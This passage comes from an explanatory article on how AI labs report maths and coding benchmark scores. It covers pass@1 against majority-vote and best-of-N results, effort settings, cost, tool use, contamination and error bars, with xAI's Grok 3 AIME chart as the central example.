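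OpenAI did better in later testing on the AIME itself. Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* at one point ranked o3-mini first, at 86.5%, and a Grok 3 Mini model at high reasoning effort third. Power would have had good support if he had said that o3-mini-high was better at the newest AIME when each model answered once.

### One sample at high effort

Teortaxes thought even this comparison was too lenient on OpenAI. In the post, Teortaxes objected to "TTC chicanery" behind o3-mini-high's pass@1 score, putting the 1 in three sets of quotation marks. TTC stands for test-time compute. A model set to high effort writes a much longer chain of reasoning before it answers, but that still counts as one sample, so a lab can use more computation on a problem and still call the score pass@1.

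The results in *MathArena* support this. These scores are all pass@1 on AIME 2025. The costs are averages per run over all the contests each model was tested on, so they only roughly indicate the cost of running the AIME alone.

| Model and effort | Pass@1 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 48.3% | $0.34 |
| o3-mini, medium | 76.7% | $0.92 |
| o3-mini, high | 86.7% | $1.92 |
| Grok 3 Mini, low | 65.0% | $0.11 |
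| Grok 3 Mini, high | 81.7% | $0.32 |
| o1, medium | 81.7% | $24.06 |

Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to high added 38 points to its score, more than twice what the vote added to Grok 3's. The higher setting multiplied the cost by less than six, while the vote multiplies it by 64. The label "pass@1" doesn't show which effort setting was used.

xAI's position looks better if models are compared at equal cost. A customer could have had six runs of Grok 3 Mini for the price of one o3-mini-high run. The 64 runs needed for a vote would have cost about $20, less than a single run of o1. However, prices don't directly measure computation, since companies set their own margins. MathArena also tested a version of Grok 3 Mini that came out after the February preview.

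The two ways of using more computation still differed in practice, because paying ChatGPT users could choose o3-mini-high from a menu and get the kind of answer that MathArena had scored. xAI told users to press the Think button to get Grok 3's reasoning, but it didn't say that the button would run 64 attempts and take a vote. wh had also asked how "think" differed from "big brain", a mode that used additional computation, but xAI's announcement doesn't mention that mode. Anyone who expected 93.3% from the Think button would probably have got closer to 77.3%.

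Lambert's question about how much computation went into the 93.3% also remained partly unanswered. The cons@64 label gave the number of samples, but xAI didn't publish how many tokens Grok 3 used in each one.

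## What a comparable score has to state

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with two AIME scores. R&D World reported the AIME 2024 results as 61.3%/80.0% for Claude and 83.9%/93.3% for Grok 3. The first figure in each pair is the single-answer score, so readers could compare the two models under the same rule.

### The scoring rule

The second figures are harder to compare because the two companies used different methods. Weights & Biases' *Evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet* explains that Grok 3's came from a majority vote over 64 answers and Claude's from "internal scoring". According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), a scoring model ranked several attempts and Anthropic submitted the best one. This is best-of-N with reranking, so the gap between Claude's 80.0% and Grok 3's 93.3% is partly due to the difference in method. Weights & Biases explained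 the scoring rules but repeated only the higher figure for each model, so its readers didn't see the scores that they could compare.

On GPQA, Claude scored 84.8% and Grok 3 scored 84.6%, but Claude's score took the computation of 256 samples and Grok 3's took that of 64. The 256 figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), which otherwise reports its results clearly. Its graphs have separate lines for the majority vote, the scoring model and pass@N. Anthropic also told users that the released product did not include parallel sampling, so they could not expect the higher scores.

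Google at first avoided voted scores. In March, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that the new model led on AIME 2025 "without test-time techniques that increase cost, like majority voting". By June, Google DeepMind's comparison table had separate rows for a "single attempt" and "multiple attempts". Grok 3 is fifth of six models on AIME 2025 in the single-attempt row. The multiple-attempts row has only two entries, 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This row has the same weakness as Anthropic's table, because Grok 3's score is a vote and Claude's used a scorer.

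Access to tools can affect a score more than the scoring rule does. OpenAI (2025) reported in April that o4-mini, using a Python interpreter, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 under pass@1 and 100% under consensus@8. It warned readers not to compare these results with scores from models without tools. Google DeepMind's table lists o4-mini at 92.7% on the same exam, presumably without Python. If so, the interpreter added about seven points and voting added half a point.

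A score also needs the year of the exam. *MathArena* compares results on the 2024 and 2025 papers, using human scores to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, probably because the older problems had got into their training data. Even the 2025 exam wasn't completely new, since *MathArena* found 8 of its problems online in similar form, most of them easy.

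### The number of runs and the margin of error

MathArena runs each model four times and Vals AI eight. Whether that is enough depends on how much a score varies between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this for nine small open models by running each 20 times on AIME 2024 and two other test sets, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The top of that range must be something other than a standard deviation, perhaps the full spread between runs, because a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their table of ten-run results, no standard deviation on AIME 2024 is above 8.9 points, which is still nearly three problems.

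Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, also shifted scores by up to 15 points. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, but each score averaged only three runs, so some of the difference may come from the choice of random seeds.

Noise of this size can be mistaken for progress. The reported gains for Open-RS, a group of models built on a small DeepSeek model, were 10 to 15 points on several maths tests. But when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models ten times each on AIME 2024, one Open-RS model averaged 28.9% and the original DeepSeek model 28.7%. They recommend running exams this small at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation, and they want labs to publish their code, prompts and model outputs.

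Neither MathArena nor Vals AI meets the ten-run standard, though the shortfall matters less for models that give steadier answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three separate eight-run averages for each model it covers. These range from 42.9% to 47.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, but only from 70.0% to 72.1% for the stronger OLMo-3-7B-Think on AIME 2026.

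The exam also has only 30 problems, which adds uncertainty that more runs can't remove. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, breaks down results on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 by year. Scores varied widely, and most models did much worse on 1994 and 2025 than on other years. The same model could therefore score many points higher or lower on one year's exam than on the next.

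If a model answers 30 problems once each and gets 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points. With k runs, the formula becomes

standard error = √((V + W/k) / 30)

where V measures how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem, and W measures how much its answers vary on the same problem. (V is the variance of the success rates p, and W is the average of p(1 − p).) Extra runs shrink only the W term. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the problems, solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. Its average is 80%, V is 0.093 and W is 0.067, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

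| Runs | For these 30 problems only | For AIME problems in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

Going from 4 runs to 64 makes the score on this exam very precise, but barely improves the estimate of how the model would do on another.

Published error bars often confuse the error for a particular set of problems with the error for AIME problems in general. MathArena calculates the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/N, where N counts every answer. Four runs of the AIME give 120 answers, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is 3.7 points. That is more than the error for these particular problems but about 40% less than the error for AIME problems in general. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations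 are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that the correct figure can be more than three times the usual one.

The US standards agency NIST addressed the same confusion in February 2026. In *New Report*, which introduces the publication AI 800-3, the agency warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can "conflate different notions of system performance". Future Ethics, a research lab, summarises the distinction as benchmark accuracy versus generalized accuracy.

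For the Grok 3 chart, the two notions lead to different conclusions. o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.4 points on single answers, and on those 30 problems the lead was almost certainly real. Judging by how o3-mini-high's answers varied, the sampling error in its four-run average was only about 2 points, and xAI could have averaged Grok 3's score over the 64 samples it drew for the vote.

It is much less certain that o3-mini-high was better at problems of this kind in general. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, which is larger than the lead. But both models were tested on the same problems, and a hard problem tends to lower both scores, so that figure overstates the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each problem and calculating the standard error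 from those differences. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 7 points, still too large to establish which model was better in general.

The exact figure depends on Grok 3's results on each problem, which xAI's announcement doesn't give. Even if the whole gap came from three problems that o3-mini-high always solved and Grok 3 never did, the evidence would be weak. If each problem were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time.

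MathArena uses a paired test for its rankings. Across four contests totaling 130 problems, it ranks GPT-5 between first and fourth, although GPT-5 has the highest average.

### Reasoning length, hidden samples and cost

A score also needs the effort setting or the number of tokens because, as Teortaxes objected, pass@1 doesn't limit how long a model reasons. Vals AI lists Grok 3 Mini twice, with 70.6% at about 5,900 tokens per problem and 85.0% at about 16,600. Google DeepMind's June table labels its OpenAI columns "High", but its notes make an exception for AIME 2025 and don't name the effort setting used for those scores.

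Some products also draw several samples before they return an answer. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) says that, according to the best reporting, o1 Pro does some kind of search over parallel attempts. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, released in July 2025, runs several agents on a question at once and combines their work. A tester who sends each problem once and grades the one answer returned would call the result pass@1, even though the product may have used as much computation as a small majority vote. Google DeepMind states in its notes that all Gemini scores are pass@1, but for its higher score on the coding test SWE-bench, it drew several attempts and had the model choose among them.

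Reporting the cost avoids this problem, because parallel attempts raise it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, did something similar when it tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. It reported 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, and said the higher score took 172 times as much computation. Its leaderboard now plots scores against cost per task.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had made the general case for this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). Without a limit on cost, an AI agent's developer can raise its accuracy slightly by calling the model repeatedly. They proposed plotting accuracy against cost and drawing a curve through the systems that are most accurate for their price. Any point on a straight line between two such systems is also achievable, because a user can send some of the questions to one and the rest to the other. A new system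 is an improvement only if it lies above the curve.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies the idea to eight benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the curve. In one comparison, one agent cost nine times as much as another, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The results also depend on whether models are compared by price or by token use. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best for its token use on three of the eight benchmarks, but for its price on only one. Token counts measure computation no more exactly than prices do, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so a lab would do best to report both.

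Among maths results, MathArena comes closest to this. In its table, GPT-5 averages 91.3% at $4.83 per contest and Grok 4 Fast averages 90.6% at $0.18. The difference in accuracy is well within the error bars, but GPT-5 cost about 27 times as much. OpenAI also published cost-performance curves for the AIME when it launched o3 and o4-mini.

Official guidance is still voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, and one of its three parts covers the analysis and reporting of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings from their work on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because a model that always solves the same 24 of 30 problems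 and one that solves each of the 30 four times out of five both score 80%, and a user would want to know which they had.

### The case for maximum-compute scores

Scores that took a lot of computation are worth publishing because they give some idea of what a model could do if computation were unlimited, and perhaps of what its successors will do with less. Balachandran and colleagues argue that simulations with extra attempts help to estimate how much future training could improve a model. Grok 3, for example, needed a majority vote over 64 answers per problem to reach 93.3% on AIME 2025, and its successor Grok 4 scored 90.8% on MathArena with single answers.

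The argument is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking exercises and OpenAI pass@12. Someone breaking into a computer can try many times and usually tell when an attempt has worked, so one success in 30 tries is a danger that a single-attempt score would understate.

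None of this justifies comparing one model's best score with another's ordinary one. A lab that wants to show what its model can do at high cost can report that score beside the single-answer score, along with the number of samples and the price, as ARC Prize did for o3.

### Beyond the AIME

The scoring rule now hardly affects leading models' AIME scores, because these models solve almost every problem in a single attempt. It still matters for small open models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that Qwen3-1.7B had an average of 33.3% and a pass@8 of 66.7% in the same set of eight runs on AIME 2026.

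On harder tests, selecting from several attempts matters for the best models too. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, the MathArena team had each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best in a knockout tournament that the model itself judged. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the points. One human grader looked at some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would probably have been below 10% without the selection.

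Coding scores also depend on these choices. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.7% of the tasks with one attempt each. Anthropic raised this to 70.3% by sampling several attempts, discarding those that broke existing tests and having a scoring model choose among the rest. A month later, Kavukcuoglu reported 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a custom agent setup, which was 6.5 points behind Claude's higher score and about level with the lower one. Even the comparison with the lower score is rough, because Anthropic left 11 of the 500 tasks out of both its figures when they would not run on its systems, and the two companies used different agent software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agent software can greatly change a model's accuracy.
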